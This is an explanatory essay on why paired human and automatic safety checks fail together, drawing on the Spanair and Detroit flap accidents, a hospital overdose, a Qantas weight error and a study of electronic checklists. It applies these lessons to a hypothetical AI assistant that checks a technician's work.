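| Take-off briefing | The crew review the planned flap setting | They left the briefing out |
| Final check at the runway | The first officer reads the actual flap position | He said "eleven" although the flaps were at zero |
| Take-off warning | An alarm sounds if the flaps are not set | It did not sound |

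At the final check, the first officer read the planned setting, eleven degrees, from the panel where the crew had entered it. He then repeated "eleven" when he should have been reading the flap indicator. The CIAIAC considers it highly unlikely that the indicator showed eleven, because separate sensors on the two wings would have had to give the same false reading. He seems to have checked the planned setting against itself instead of against the indicator. The captain couldn't check the answer because he was turning onto the runway and had to look outside.

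The commission attributes the mistake to expectation, as Dismukes and Berman did with the captain who looked straight at a switch and misread it. Pope's *Checklists* (1991), which summarizes Degani and Wiener's research for the aviation industry, reports that many pilots recalled making this kind of mistake.

The four chances to correct the error were not independent, because the same two people were responsible for all of them, in the same hurry and after the same interruption. The first officer was also worried about whether the automatic throttle would work, and brought it up repeatedly. These conditions made the departure a hard case in Eckhardt and Lee's terms. All four chances were therefore more likely to fail together than once in 10,000 departures, which would be the rate if each failed independently one time in ten.

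The warning's failure and the crew's distraction may also have had the same cause. Investigators examined a relay in the system that signals to other equipment whether the aircraft is on the ground. A fault in that relay could have disabled the take-off warning, which works only on the ground, and left the probe's heater running on the ground, causing the overheating that delayed and distracted the crew. The CIAIAC could not reliably establish why the warning failed.

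COPAC, the Spanish pilots' professional association, wrote *Revisión Independiente Informe CIAIAC A-032/2008* (2012) to correct parts of the official report that, in its view, lead readers to misinterpret the conclusions.

### Automatic checks that fail without notice

A warning system that has lost power is silent, just as it is when it detects no fault. The CIAIAC thinks this silence misled the Spanair crew even after take-off, because they would have still believed the flaps were set. When the stall alarm sounded during the flight, which lasted only ten seconds, the first officer announced an engine failure.

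After the Detroit crash, the manufacturer advised airlines to test the take-off warning before every flight. Spanair's checklists didn't include the test, and it became compulsory in the European Union only in October 2008, two months after the Madrid crash.

The interval between tests matters a great deal when a fault has no visible signs. Suppose the link between the pump's gauge and the assistant fails once in 10,000 jobs, with no change on the assistant's screen. Testing the link before every job limits the fault to at most one job in 10,000. If the link is tested every hundred jobs, the fault will go unnoticed for about 50 jobs on average, or 0.5% of the total. The test has to make the assistant respond to a known fault, such as a false pressure reading on a training rig.

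The NTSB notes that a preflight test can't reveal a failure that happens afterwards. It recommended that the fault light also come on when the unit loses power. The equivalent for the pump assistant would be to display the time of its last gauge reading and tell the technician when the readings stop.

A check that works properly can still miss an error if it uses the wrong reference. According to *Safety Pilot Landmark Accidents*, a series from the American pilots' association AOPA, the flap warning on the Northwest aircraft compared the flap lever with the value the crew had entered in a cockpit computer. If a crew entered the wrong flap setting and moved the lever to match, the warning would find no mismatch, however often they tested it.

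### An order for 38½ tablets

In 2013, a hospital's automated checks confirmed a huge overdose because they compared the dose with an incorrect order. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes the case in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015). A doctor at UCSF's children's hospital meant to order 160 milligrams of an antibiotic, or one tablet, for a 16-year-old boy. She typed "160" into a field set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The boy weighed 38.6 kilograms, so the computer calculated a dose of 6,176 milligrams, or about 38½ tablets.

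| Check | What it compared | Why the order passed |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to the doctor | The dose with the usual range | She dismissed the alert |
| Pharmacist's review | The order with the dose he expected | He also saw an alert, but approved the order |
| Dispensing robot | The tablets with the order | They matched |
| Bar-code scan | The medicine and patient with the order | They matched |
| Nurse | The number of tablets with what seemed normal | She found it odd, but the scan had confirmed it |

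The boy swallowed the tablets and later had a seizure, but survived.

The robot and the scanner both worked. They confirmed that the boy's dose matched the doctor's order, but neither could detect that she had ordered the wrong amount. A second scan or a more reliable scanner would have confirmed the same 38½ tablets. An assistant that checks the technician's valve against a wrong isolation sheet has the same limitation.

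The alert compared the dose with a separate reference, the usual range of doses, and detected the error, so the doctor's mistake was not a joint miss at that stage. The doctor and the pharmacist overrode a correct warning, partly because the system produced so many unimportant ones. People could dismiss the alert for a dose nearly 39 times too large, just as they could for a mild excess. Blocking extreme doses until someone re-entered them might have helped more than adding another check against the order.

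The nurse, who was working outside her usual unit, deferred to the scan. Automation researchers call this a commission error, because she followed the computer even though the number of tablets in front of her contradicted it. Her deference was reasonable in part, since the scan was good evidence that she had the ordered medicine for the right patient, but she took it as evidence that the dose was right.

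### Two pilots, one wrong weight

Two people can agree on a wrong answer even when they have made separate mistakes. In August 2014, the crew of a Qantas Boeing 737 leaving Sydney for Darwin needed the aircraft's weight to calculate its take-off speeds and engine thrust. One pilot added up the weight incorrectly, and the other entered it incorrectly. Both arrived at a figure ten tonnes too low, so they found no disagreement when they cross-checked. The calculated speeds and thrust were also too low, and the tail touched the runway during take-off, though the aircraft landed safely in Darwin.

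The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated and described these as two independent data-entry errors. Independent mistakes seldom produce the same wrong number, so a match is normally reassuring. But some slips are much more common than others. Someone adding a column of figures can easily forget to carry a one, someone typing can easily hit the next key, and either slip can change the same digit. This case therefore lies somewhere between coincidence and errors that match because the task is hard for both checkers in the same way.

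Another check, of a speed that depends on the aircraft's weight, could have exposed the error. The ATSB found this check ineffective because crews could misinterpret the airline's instructions for it. Pilots can also ask whether the weight is plausible for a nearly full aircraft on a long flight. Like the alert for an unusual dose, that question doesn't depend on either pilot's arithmetic.

### Replaying accidents with an electronic checklist

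Automatic checks failed in these cases, but a better automatic check would probably have caught many other errors in the record. Boorman, a Boeing employee who worked on the 777's electronic checklist, tried to estimate how many accidents such a checklist would have prevented. He searched accidents between late 1978 and 2001 involving two-person crews on Western-built jets with at least 100 seats, or cargo aircraft of similar size. He chose 81 of several hundred candidates for close study.

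Two Boeing employees, a 777 instructor and a checklist designer, reviewed each accident together. They first estimated the probability that the crew had made a checklist error. They assigned 1 when the error was clearly documented, between 0.40 and 0.75 when it was probable, and 0 when another explanation was equally plausible. They then estimated the probability that an electronic checklist would have prevented the accident, and multiplied the two estimates to get a partial "save". For example, a probable error at 0.5 and a prevention estimate of 0.8 would count as 0.4 of an accident prevented.

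| Checklist design | Accidents prevented | Share of the 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the crew's place, but has no link to the aircraft's systems | 8.3 | 10% |
| Boeing 777 design, with sensed items and automatic selection of emergency checklists | 15.2 | 19% |
| The same, with an alert if the take-off or landing checklist is incomplete | 19.5 | 24% |

Linking the checklist to the aircraft nearly doubled the estimated benefit.

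In one accident, in Houston in 1996, the captain of a DC-9 skipped the checklist item that sets the hydraulic pumps to high pressure, and the flaps and landing gear did not extend normally. Alarms sounded during the approach, but the pilots were too busy controlling the fast-moving aircraft to work out what they meant. They also skipped the landing checklist, and the captain landed with the wheels up. Everyone got out safely. An electronic checklist would have kept its marker on the skipped item, showing the omission long before the crew became overloaded.

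Boorman also examined how the 777's checklist system would have affected the Detroit accident. The first officer had read the before-take-off checklist although the crew had never done the taxi checklist. The 777's system always displays the next unfinished checklist, so it would have shown him the taxi checklist instead, with the flaps marked incomplete. Boorman thinks this would very probably have prevented the crash. But the 777 design doesn't prevent a crew from omitting every checklist for that phase of flight.

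The third design, which didn't exist at the time, adds an alert for that error and accounts for another 4.3 prevented accidents. But this alert is also an automatic warning, and it would not have helped in Detroit if it had lost power too.

Boorman acknowledges that the two analysts were "not unbiased", that nobody had tested their estimates experimentally, and that the search probably missed some accidents. The study also didn't compare electronic checklists with other remedies, such as better training.

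The method counts accidents that an electronic checklist would have prevented, but not ones it might have caused. The NASA simulator results on the wrong engine suggested that crews with electronic checklists might rely on them and look less at the instruments. If they do, some flights that ended safely with paper checklists would have ended in accidents with electronic ones, and a collection of past accidents doesn't include those flights. The 15.2 is therefore an estimate of the benefit before subtracting any harm.

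### Why accidents don't give a failure rate

Accidents of this kind happen only when every check has failed. If either the taxi checklist or the warning had worked in Detroit, there would have been no accident to report. In such reports, the second check therefore fails 100% of the time after the first has failed, whatever the true rate is.

In the pump example, reports on individual errors that both the technician and the assistant missed would look alike whether the plant had 50 of these joint misses, as with independent checks, or 318, as with a phi of 0.41. To tell the difference, an investigator would need to count the errors that one of the checkers caught.

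Accident files also make lapses look more dangerous than they usually are. Turner and Huntley (1991), in *The Use and Design of Flightcrew Checklists and Manuals*, a study for the US aviation regulator, found 21 NTSB investigations from 1983 to 1986 in which a crew had misused a checklist or the checklist was defective. The aircraft was badly damaged or destroyed in 17 of them, but the NTSB mostly investigates flights on which something has gone seriously wrong. When Berman observed 60 ordinary flights, he saw 194 deviations from checklist procedures, and all 60 flights landed safely.

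Reports of incidents that ended well can supply some of the missing cases. The CIAIAC searched NASA's confidential database, where American pilots can report their own mistakes. It found 88 reports from 1988 to 2009 in which a take-off warning had sounded because the flaps were wrongly set. In these cases the automatic check caught an error the crew had missed.

These figures can't be used to calculate a reliable rate at which the warning fails when the flaps are set wrongly. For the same period, the commission describes five take-offs without flaps in which the warning failed or probably failed. Combining those five failures with the 88 successes would give a failure rate of about 5%, but the five cases come from several countries, while the 88 come mostly from American pilots who chose to report. Many crews who heard the warning, stopped and set the flaps presumably never wrote to NASA,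 and including them would lower the rate. Some crews may also have taken off with a slightly wrong setting and never found out, and counting those flights would raise it.

Two of the five cases began with the same joint miss as the Madrid crash but were not fatal. In 2005, the stall warning activated on a Boeing 737 about 100 feet above the ground as it left Washington, and the first officer noticed that the flaps were retracted and extended them. In 2007, an MD-83 leaving Lanzarote rolled from side to side, at times by almost 60 degrees, until it had gained enough speed to fly normally. An open circuit breaker had made its take-off warning behave as if the aircraft were already in the air. A few seconds and a few knots can determine whether a joint miss becomes an accident, so even a complete list of accidents would leave out many joint misses.

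A search found no published accident investigation from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI assistant and a person both checked a procedure and missed the error. This is weak evidence of how safe such assistants are, because few have been in use for long and investigators might not be able to reconstruct what one had done. In the Detroit accident, a missing echo on a recording showed investigators that the warning had no power. To investigate a failure at the pump, they would need the camera images, sensor readings and version of the procedure that the assistant had at each step, as well as the log of ticks it displayed.
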